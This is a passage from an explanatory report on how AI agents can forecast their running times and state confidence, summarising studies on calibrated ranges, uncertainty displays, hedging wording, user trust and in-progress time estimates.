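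This preference makes some sense, because the narrow range gives a slightly better single estimate even though it misses the true value. Its midpoint, 145, is off by 14, while the wide range's midpoint, 175, is off by 16.

Software professionals also prefer narrow ranges. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) showed 37 of them the records of two fictional developers, who had each given "90% sure" ranges for the effort needed on five tasks. One developer's ranges contained the actual effort on three of the tasks. The other's were about three times as wide and contained it on four. All but two of the 37 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought that this developer knew more about how to do the tasks.

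The professionals' choice of the narrow ranges makes sense if they read the ranges as rough indications, but it was a poor one if they took the "90%" literally. By the interval score (lower is better), the wide ranges are better as 90% ranges, at 15.8 compared with 23.7. The two sets are practically equal as 80% ranges, and the narrow ones are better as 60% ranges, at 8.7 compared with 12.8.

The same people tolerated low confidence better than wide ranges. When both developers gave identical ranges that were right three times out of five, 15 professionals preferred the developer who claimed to be 90% sure and 14 preferred the one who claimed 60%. So if an agent's 90% range is too wide to be useful, it could give a narrower range and state the lower odds.

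### How often experts' ranges are right

People who give ranges also tend to make them too narrow. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 43 people 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and told them to give ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it 43% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. The instruction to be 95% sure made little difference, since another group gave ranges about as wide when they could choose any level of precision they felt comfortable with, as if a friend had asked.

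Jørgensen and colleagues found the same problem in software projects. In three industrial projects, developers gave a minimum and maximum effort for 49 activities, and values outside these limits were supposed to be very unlikely. The ranges contained the actual effort for only 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities in the three projects. In 13 student projects, ranges meant to be 90% certain were right 62% of the time on average.

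The researchers then asked 105 programming students to estimate one task. Different groups were asked for ranges they were 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% sure would include the actual effort. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in all the others. If the 50% ranges were right and effort followed a bell curve, the 99% ranges should have been almost four times as wide. But each student saw only one percentage, and Jørgensen and colleagues expect that someone asked for both a 50% and a 99% range would make the 99% range wider.

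Experts have little chance to discover that their ranges are too narrow. Only three of the more than 100 projects studied had both ranges for individual activities and records of actual effort to compare them with. Experts may also have a reason to keep their ranges narrow. One developer said very wide ranges would make him look incompetent. Yaniv and Foster add that listeners can judge at once whether an estimate is informative, but learn only later whether it was accurate. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that narrow ranges may therefore come from a habit that works well in everyday conversation and that small rewards in an experiment won't change. Human raters could train an agent into the same habit.

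Yaniv and Foster suggest using the width of a range to judge how large the error might be, since wider ranges went with larger errors (a correlation of 0.76). But large quantities tend to have both wide ranges and large errors. When Jørgensen and colleagues measured width and error relative to the size of the estimate, they found no significant correlation in the software projects.

How to interpret a narrow range also depends on whether a user is comparing forecasters or tasks. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) reports that people who gave narrower ranges were right less often, while questions that drew narrower ranges on average were answered correctly more often. An agent that always gives narrow ranges may be overconfident, so its ranges shouldn't reassure users until someone has checked how often they contain the actual result.

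### Asking for odds instead of end points

Experts can judge uncertainty better if someone else chooses the range and they only estimate how likely it is to be right. Jørgensen's *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* (2004) describes an experiment with 29 developers and project managers who estimated the effort needed for a series of tasks. Half gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the actual effort. The other half gave a best estimate, then the probability that the actual effort would fall between half and double that estimate. Everyone learned the actual effort after each task.

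| Tasks | 90% ranges that were right | Stated odds for half-to-double ranges | Half-to-double ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| 1–10 | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| 21–30 | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The people who chose their own end points were still overconfident after 30 tasks with feedback, while the others were close to calibrated throughout.

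Jørgensen repeated the comparison on 70 real projects at two companies, randomly assigning each project to one of the two methods. The 90% ranges contained the actual result 74% of the time. On the other projects, estimators separately gave the odds that the work would take more than half and less than double their estimate. They were 88% confident on average and right 87% of the time. Only 23 projects used this method, so the nearly perfect match is partly luck. The method corrected estimators' overall level of confidence but didn't make them any better at telling uncertain projects from predictable ones.

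Jørgensen offers two explanations. People can answer "how likely is it to take more than double?" by recalling how many past projects did, whereas finding a 90% limit takes more calculation. And someone who didn't choose the range doesn't risk looking incompetent if it is wide. Only the first explanation clearly applies to agents, and only if the harness gives them a record of past runs. The method has another advantage for agents, because the user can supply the time that matters, as in "How likely are you to finish before my 4:00 meeting?"

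A range from half to double the forecast, based on NASA's guidelines for early software estimates, would be too narrow for current agents to be 90% sure that it contains the actual running time. Fable 5.1's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6, so probably fewer than half of its running times fell within that range.

### What bus riders do with uncertain times

Researchers have used bus apps to test whether people make better decisions when they can see how uncertain a prediction is. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that shows a single predicted arrival time. One user had stayed at home because the app showed a delay, then missed the bus when it came on time.

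One display of predicted bus arrivals stacks dots above a timeline. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. A rider who is willing to miss one bus in ten counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time the second dot marks. In a test with 541 people, estimates of a 50% probability typically varied by 11 percentage points with 20 dots, compared with 13 with a smooth curve or 100 dots and 16 with 50 stripes. People can count a few dots at a glance, but with 100 they probably judge the area instead.

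Kay and colleagues kept the single predicted time in their design because bus riders want something they can read quickly. They placed it among the dots that show its uncertainty, so that nobody would see the prediction alone. Some riders didn't want the extra information, and five worried that they would have to blame themselves instead of the app when they missed a bus.

People can read a probability correctly and still make a bad decision, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions directly in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Each of the 408 participants decided 40 times when to leave for a simulated bus. They earned coins for time at home or at their destination and lost coins for waiting at the stop.

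By the last decision, people who saw 50 dots could expect to earn 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single time. Their decisions were also more consistent. A display that marked the 50% and 95% ranges around the most likely time was among the weakest, so a range is not always much better than a single number. The dots let riders choose their own level of risk instead of limiting them to the levels a designer picked for the range.

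Some participants instead read a sentence giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. Sentences with a 60% or 99% chance worked nearly as well as 20 dots, but those with an 85% chance were little better than a single time. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may have treated 85% like 99%, and that one probability can't suit every decision. Only about 40 people used each display, so the poor result for 85% could also be partly luck.

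*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that an ideal reasoner would have done equally well with the single time. Each predicted time in the experiment matched only one pattern of possible arrivals, so someone who knew the patterns could work out the uncertainty from the prediction. The dots helped by making this information easier to use. An agent's range can also add information, because two tasks with the same best guess of 15 minutes can have very different chances of taking an hour.

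### Building a range from a log

The log of 20 bug fixes can be shown in the same way, with one dot for each run.

| Running time | Past runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | ●●●●●●●●●●● |
| 11 to 20 minutes | ●●●●● |
| 21 to 30 minutes | ● |
| 31 to 40 minutes | ● |
| Over 40 minutes | ●● |

A programmer who can accept being late once in ten runs ignores the last two dots and plans for 40 minutes.

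If there is only room for a range, the harness can leave out the shortest 10% and the longest 10% of runs, and quote the shortest and longest times that remain. For this log, that gives 6 to 32 minutes, which contains 16 of the 20 runs. On average, though, the range will contain about 71% of new runs, not 80%. As in conformal prediction, a new run that resembles the old ones is equally likely to land in any of the 21 gaps between and around the 20 recorded times. Only 15 of those gaps lie between the third-shortest run (6 minutes) and the 18th (32 minutes), so the chance of landing in the range is 15/21.

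| Range | Width | Past runs inside | New runs expected inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 minutes | 7 minutes | 11 of 20 | 48% |
| 6 to 32 minutes | 26 minutes | 16 of 20 | 71% |
| 5 to 50 minutes | 45 minutes | 18 of 20 | 81% |
| 4 to 105 minutes | 101 minutes | 20 of 20 | 90% |

To get 80% coverage from so few runs, a harness should quote 5 to 50 minutes. With 200 runs, leaving out the shortest 10% and longest 10% would give 79% coverage, so the range would hardly need correcting.

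The harness should then check the range on runs it didn't use to build the range. If the range really covers 80% of runs, 12 or fewer of the next 20 will fall inside it only about 3% of the time, so a result that low suggests the range is too narrow or the tasks have changed. Fourteen out of 20 would not be unusual.

Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, recommends making ranges as informative as possible while keeping them calibrated. But choosing the narrowest range can hurt the user. The narrowest range that contains 16 of the 20 bug fixes is 4 to 18 minutes, and the other four all took longer than 18 minutes. A harness should therefore count early and late misses separately, and for most users it can allow more early misses than late ones.

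### Adding up the steps

A harness might keep records for individual steps but need a range for the whole task. Adding up the steps' 90th percentiles usually makes the upper end of the range too high, as it does for a long queue of tasks, because the sum is based on every step running late in the same run.

Suppose a task has four independent steps. Each takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the times vary) of 4 minutes, and the times follow a bell curve. The 90th percentile of each step is 10 + 1.28 × 4, or about 15 minutes, so the four percentiles add up to about 60 minutes. But steps that finish early often offset steps that run late. The standard deviation of the sum of *k* such steps grows with √*k*, not with *k*, so here it is 4 × √4 = 8 minutes. The whole task's 90th percentile is therefore 40 + 1.28 × 8, or about 50 minutes. The task would take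 longer than the sum of the four percentiles only about once in 200 runs.

The same thing happens at the early end, where the steps' 10th percentiles add up to 19 minutes, although the 10th percentile for the whole task is 30. Adding up the steps' percentiles would turn a range of 30 to 50 minutes into one of 19 to 61, about twice as wide.

In the industrial projects that Jørgensen and colleagues studied, the actual effort for most activities fell outside the estimated range. The estimates of total effort were still off by only 6% to 15%, because errors on individual activities cancelled out.

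Errors don't cancel if they have the same cause. If a slow server delays every step in proportion, adding up the steps' 90th percentiles gives the correct 90th percentile for the whole task. If steps occasionally take extremely long, this sum can be too low, as it was for the queue of four bug fixes. If the harness has no records of the whole task, it can randomly pick a past time for each step, add up the times, and repeat this a thousand times to see how the totals vary. This again assumes that the steps are independent.

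### Wording the forecast

Suppose the records for another kind of task show that 10% of runs end within 10 minutes, half within 15 and 90% within 40. An agent could tell the user this in several ways.

| Wording | Decision it helps with | What the user might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "10 to 40 minutes" | When to start checking for a result, and when to suspect a problem | It will probably take 25 minutes, and never more than 40 |
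| "Usually 15 minutes, sometimes 40" | Whether to wait or start another job | 40 minutes is the longest it can take |
| "90% likely within 40 minutes" | What time to promise a customer | It will probably take nearly 40 minutes |

"10 to 40 minutes" is brief, but it leaves out the most likely time and the chance that the actual time will fall outside the range. Users who take the midpoint as the best guess will expect to wait 25 minutes, although half the runs finish within 15. Users can also misread what the end points refer to. When a weather forecast gives a range for the day's high temperature, some readers mistake the lower end for the night's low. A user might similarly think that 10 minutes is for a simple fix and 40 for a thorough one.

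People also treat the end points of a range as a boundary between right and wrong. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) argues that they see a value just outside a range as different in kind from one just inside it. If the range ends at 40 minutes, a run of 39 minutes would make the agent look right and one of 41 would make it look wrong, though the user waits almost equally long. Even if this range is perfectly calibrated, one run in five will fall outside it, so the agent should tell the user that the range holds "8 times out of 10".

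"Usually 15 minutes, sometimes 40" gives the typical wait and a warning about long runs in ordinary language. But people disagree about how often "sometimes" means, and a developer can't check whether the agent used the word correctly. A developer can check "90% likely within 40 minutes", and it is useful to someone with a deadline, but someone deciding whether to wait can't tell from it that the run will probably be much shorter.

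The agent can cover both decisions in one sentence: "Probably about 15 minutes, and 90% likely within 40." This keeps the quick answer that bus riders wanted and leaves out the early end of the range, which few users need.

A range is too wide if it doesn't help the user decide what to do. For example, Fable 5.1's 15-minute forecast has a 90% range of 2 to 105 minutes, which is almost no help to the programmer in deciding whether to wait. The agent can still help by giving her the odds that the run will end by a time she cares about. If Fable's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the run has roughly a 75% chance of ending within half an hour.

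Sometimes an agent knows too little to give useful odds. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little about a question often can't give an informative answer they are confident in. Participants could make their answers as wide as they liked, but often gave narrow ones they weren't confident in. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it instead.

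## How do users react to an AI system's stated confidence?

People believe an AI system's answer more when the system sounds sure of it and less when it hedges. This helps them only if the system sounds surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones and they can do something useful about a doubtful answer.

Experiments on stated confidence measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is what people think of the system, usually measured by questionnaire. Reliance is whether they accept, check or ignore its output. Decision quality is how often their final decisions are right.

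Suppose an agent gives the programmer ten bug fixes, five good and five bad, and she accepts four of each. She is right about five of the ten. If a warning makes her more cautious about everything, she might accept three of each, and she is still right about five. If the warning instead makes her reject two more of the bad fixes, she is right about seven. Her reliance falls from eight fixes to six in both cases, but her decisions improve only in the second.

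### What readers infer from wording and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer, and readers couldn't see that probability.

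In one experiment, 122 people read AI models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only about 0.6. The explanations therefore left out information the models had about their likely mistakes.

Another experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were much more confident in an answer that came with "I am sure" than in one that came with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long report at the end of an agent's run could raise the programmer's confidence in the same way, whether or not the fix works.

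When the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. But the readers' own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a similar result from 2020, in which confidence scores changed what people accepted but not how well they decided, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

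Users gain little from knowing that an answer is doubtful if they can't find a better one. A programmer who doubts a fix can run more tests or read the code, so she may benefit more than these participants did.

### Hedging at random

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were right. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

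| Group | Agreed with the AI | Intention to use it (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 2.91 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.36 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | n/a | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved people's answers compared with no hedges, but significantly reduced their agreement with the system and their intention to use it. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these. A developer who measured only intention to use would have removed the first-person hedges, even though they improved people's answers the most.

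The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. People who saw first-person hedges did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers, so the hedges seem to have made them more careful in general. This caution was worthwhile because the AI was right only half the time, while people working without the AI were right 74% of the time. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same caution could have made people's answers worse.

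### Labels, percentages and sentences

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of displaying confidence in a much larger experiment, using data collected in June 2025. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others.

Some participants saw the chatbot's confidence labeled high or low, either in plain text or in a more prominent bubble. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" with source icons. The rest saw the answer with only source icons, or the answer alone.

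The stated level of confidence had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The effect didn't differ significantly between formats, so there is no sign that people responded more strongly to a drop from 85% to 30% than to a change of label.

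Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. The comparison combines right and wrong answers, and more trust in wrong answers does harm, so this result doesn't show that labels are better. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed between formats, and it was 1.9 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

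The experiment measured opinions rather than decisions, and each person saw only one answer. Someone who sees 85% on one task and 30% on another can compare them, which may make the numbers more useful. The group that saw sentences also saw sources, so we can't tell from the results what effect the sentences had on their own.

### Marking the doubtful parts

An agent could also mark which parts of its work it doubts, so the user knows what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this on 192 people, 48 per group. It used medical questions like those of Kim and colleagues, and the AI again got half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted.

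| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, although a warning should make them agree less when half the answers are wrong.

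People checked the AI's answers less when they saw an uncertainty score for each reasoning step. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues see this as a shift from independent checking towards reliance on the AI's own cues. But searching less may have been partly sensible, because people who saw the scores searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. People shown no uncertainty information didn't search at significantly different rates for wrong and right answers.

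The displays also differed in design and in how the researchers calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences. The scores may have been too inaccurate to help, since they came from GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and the researchers deliberately didn't select for good scores.

### Words or numbers?

Small differences in wording can greatly change how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it.

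| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only 25 responses. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the 40-point difference between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large for that. People were also split almost evenly on whether to rely on a "pretty sure" answer. They may have understood the phrase differently or needed different levels of certainty before relying on an answer.

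Warren and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people differ widely in what they consider "very confident". "Likely" has the same problem. If an agent uses it for any chance of success between 55% and 90%, a programmer can't tell from the word whether to prepare a fallback.

People can agree on how large a percentage is but disagree about what it refers to, as they do with a chance of rain. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about confidence displays like the ones in their experiment. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although percentages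 received the lowest trust ratings in the large experiment.

Mislavsky (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, reports that when people hear several forecasts, they average numerical ones but count each verbal one as further evidence. If a coding agent and a testing agent both give a fix a 60% chance of working, the programmer will tend to conclude 60%, but if both call success "likely", she may conclude that it is very likely.

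When two agents each report a 60% chance of success, the combined chance depends on whether their evidence is separate. If the chance would be 50% without the agents' evidence, and each has separate evidence that raises it to 60%, the combined chance is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. If both agents looked at the same code and noticed the same things, the chance stays at 60%. The user can't tell which case applies, so it would be better for the harness to combine the estimates and show one number.

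An agent could give both a word and a number, such as "likely, about 70%". The number would show what the agent means by "likely", and the word would help users who find percentages hard to interpret. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* includes a similar phrase, "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users. None of the experiments described here compared a word, a number and the two together, so they can't show whether the combination helps.

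### Do users punish candour?

An agent that admits a 30% chance of failure might lose users to one that always sounds certain. Some research supports this concern. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, review studies in which people took confidence as a sign of knowledge and preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates. People also preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been right. The software professionals who preferred narrow but unreliable ranges behaved similarly.

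An adviser can sound confident while giving an uncertain forecast. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons tested these separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, people were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. They disliked a confident adviser's use of "probably", though, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

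Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system, but an impersonal hedge did not. An agent that gives "a 70% chance that the tests pass" sounds as if it has assessed the task, while "I'm not sure this will work" could suggest that it hasn't. First-person wording may also weaken claims of certainty, judging by the title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024).

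Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people follow uncertain advice, not just whether they like it. In 12 studies, 17,615 people forecast sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's survey answers. They then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a range, and in most of the studies chose between that guess and their own. In the sports studies, people chose the adviser's guess about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range.

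The persuasive effect of giving a range didn't depend on the quality of the advice. In one study, some participants received forecasts with a large random error added, and a range did not make them warier of those forecasts. So a range can make an agent more persuasive without improving the user's decisions.

People also differ in how they judge confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but reflective thinking made no difference when the situation itself was highly certain. An agent that gave itself a 70% chance of renaming a file correctly would probably not seem more expert, even to reflective thinkers.

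A more serious limit of this research is that the advisers were forecasting events they had no part in. The studies show that people accept uncertainty about such events, but they might be less forgiving when an agent is uncertain about its own work. A 60% forecast for a basketball game doesn't reflect badly on the forecaster, who isn't playing. When an agent gives itself a 60% chance of fixing a bug, the user may blame the agent for the 40% chance of failure.

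### When the stated confidence is wrong

People react badly when they discover that an AI system's confident answer was wrong. In the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the 5-point scale when an answer turned out to be wrong, and it fell most when the system had expressed confidence in that answer. One interviewee said that after such an error he would "probably not use AI again". Another found a wrong answer easier to accept if the system had shown low confidence.

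People can learn to correct for bias in an AI system's stated confidence if they keep finding out whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people play 50 rounds of a game in which an AI judged which colour of dots was more common. The AI was right half the time. Players guessed whether it was right using only its stated confidence, and learned the answer after every round.

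| AI's stated confidence | Correct guesses, rounds 1–10 | Correct guesses, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end of one experiment, people did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of players hadn't learned this pattern by the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

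Li and Steyvers describe what players learned with the formula

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence.

This equation has the same form as the Platt scaling that a harness can apply to an agent's odds. *b* is a player's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the player responds to its confidence. After each round, the model adjusts both in proportion to how wrong the player's expectation was. Players began with some trust in the AI and treated a stated 50% as about 65%.

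Developers can't count on users to make this correction. In the game, the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, so a player who knew the pattern could be right 97% of the time. The odds that agents gave for bug fixes had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.65. With an AUROC of 0.6 and half the answers right, a player who knew the pattern perfectly would be right only about 57% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions of confidence. The players also saw 50 results within about nine minutes, whereas a programmer might see only a few a day.

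What people see of a system's results also matters more than the confidence it states. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which stated confidence influenced whether people believed a system's predictions, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies, people who first saw the forecasting model's past predictions and the results followed its advice about 9 percentage points more often. (Some of that effect may have come from learning what a typical score looks like.)

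An agent could support its stated odds of success with its track record, for example "40 of my last 50 fixes in this project passed the tests". Overconfidence is most likely to win users' trust when they have no such record and can't easily check the work, which is also when it can do the most harm.

### Odds given before a long task

Most of these experiments concern an answer that the user can already read. The main experiment by Poelitz and colleagues comes closest to an agent at work. In it, 210 people judged an AI's moves in a puzzle. They read recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which piece to place and the AI reported that it had done so, though only 36% of its moves were correct. For each move, participants chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction.

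The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. It counts accepting a correct move and not accepting a wrong one as good decisions.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With a description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
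| With a description, and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| The usual message and the puzzle board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the AI's usual message, people couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones at all. Well-placed hedges helped them almost as much as seeing the board. But the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed the hedges, and an agent can't know that.

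The hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty barely singled out wrong moves, since 69% of the moves they marked were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. When they marked a correct move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people decided no better with these hedges than with the description alone. The description was more dependable because people could compare it with the instruction. Similarly, an agent that is unlikely to succeed might help the programmer more by telling her exactly which files it changed and which tests it ran.

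Even in this experiment, people judged work that the AI had already done. The programmer has to decide before a long task whether to hand it over, how closely to supervise it and whether to prepare a fallback, all without a result to inspect. None of the experiments described here tested how an agent's stated odds affect those decisions.

The stated chance of success could matter more before the agent starts, because the user has little else to go on, or it could matter less, because she already has an opinion of the agent from earlier runs. Probabilities did improve decisions made in advance in the road-salting games, but the forecaster in those games wasn't the one doing the work.

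To fill this gap, researchers could show people an agent's stated odds of success on each task, let them choose which tasks to hand over, and add up the time they lose to failed runs, unnecessary fallbacks and work the agent could have done. The agent would also have to attempt the tasks people kept, so that researchers could tell whether keeping them was a mistake.

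## What should an agent report while it is working?

An agent's initial estimate can be out of date long before the run ends. Suppose the agent told the programmer "about 15 minutes" and is still working after 15. A countdown would now be at zero. The agent can now estimate the remaining time only from the runs in the log that took longer than 15 minutes. The next table shows this estimate, calculated from the 20 bug fixes.

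| Time so far | Runs still going | Median further wait | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 20 | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 18 | 5.5 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 8 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 17 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 20 minutes | 32 minutes |

As a run continues, the expected remaining time falls at first and then rises. A run that has already lasted 30 minutes typically needs another 20, twice as long as a new run takes from start to finish. That figure comes from only three runs, too few to trust, but the pattern is common in work where a few runs get stuck.

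If *T* is the running time, the average further wait after *t* minutes is the mean of *T* − *t* over the runs with *T* > *t*. As *t* grows, this average can fall, stay the same or rise. It falls when an agent converts 300 files at a steady rate. It stays the same if a run has the same chance of ending in the next minute however long it has lasted. It rises when very long runs are more common than they would be in that case, as they are in this log.

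The chance of success also falls, from 80% at the start to 60% for runs still going at minute 15. Together, these changes can reverse a decision. Suppose a customer is waiting for the fix, and the programmer could write it by hand in 25 minutes if the agent fails. At the start, using the agent means an average wait of 18 + 0.2 × 25 = 23 minutes, which is slightly better than 25. At minute 15, continuing to wait for the agent means an average of another 31 + 0.4 × 25 = 41 minutes, so she should start on the fix herself. The 15 minutes already gone don't affect the choice, because they are lost either way.

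### Measuring progress

The table uses only the time elapsed, but a harness can also see how much of the work is done. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents, assumes that the rest of a task will go as fast as the part already finished. If a share *p* is finished after *t* minutes, then

remaining time = *t* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If 4 of 10 equal parts are finished after 8 minutes, the formula gives 12 more minutes. If the agent then discovers 4 more parts, the estimate rises to 20 minutes, although the work hasn't slowed down. Early in a task, a small difference in progress also changes the estimate a lot. After one minute, the formula gives 19 more minutes if 5% of the work is finished and 9 if 10% is. *EffGen* therefore lists the finishing time as unknown until 10% of the work is done.

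*AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses a small model to split the task into phases and estimate how long each will take. During the run, it compares this plan with the phases completed, tools called and tokens generated, then adjusts its estimate of the remaining time based on the speed so far. *JS²* (2026) counts remaining steps instead of minutes, because the time per step varies with the load on the system. If the agent has a plan, *JS²* subtracts the steps taken from the steps planned. Otherwise, it uses records of past tasks at a similar point. TokenCast, from Ouyang and colleagues, also updates its token forecast during the run.

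### Asking the agent after every step

A harness could also ask the agent how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues tested how well agents answer. They had an agent work through a task and logged each step and the tokens it used. Then they showed the same model the log up to each step except the last, with a summary of the tokens used so far, and asked how many more it would need. The model gave a range or said it could no longer finish within the budget. The researchers asked after the run because estimating during it would have used tokens and changed the total.

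The experiments used four environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, questions that each require several searches; SWE-bench, real software issues; and a simulated electronics supplier that had to reach a cash target within limits on money, weeks and storage space. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. All had their reasoning set low or switched off, so they might estimate better at higher settings.

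| Environment | Tasks completed | Ranges that contained the true remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software issues | 33–72% | 7–44% |
| Questions with searches | 35–76% | 0–37% |
| Box puzzles | 7–56% | 9–46% |
| Electronics supplier | n/a | 17–50% |

The figures run from the worst model to the best, and the ranges come from runs that succeeded. The models were prompted to give the tightest ranges that would contain the true value, but were given no confidence level, so 90% isn't the right standard. Still, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges missed the true value more than half the time.

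In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones, but task completion correlated only weakly with estimate accuracy (about 0.35). Opus answered the most search questions correctly (76%), but only 23% of its cost ranges for search questions contained the true cost, compared with 37% of Sonnet's.

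For the electronics supplier, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a formula that assumes each remaining step will use as much storage or money as the average step so far. The models usually predicted storage use better, especially early in the run, but the formula was often about as good at predicting money.

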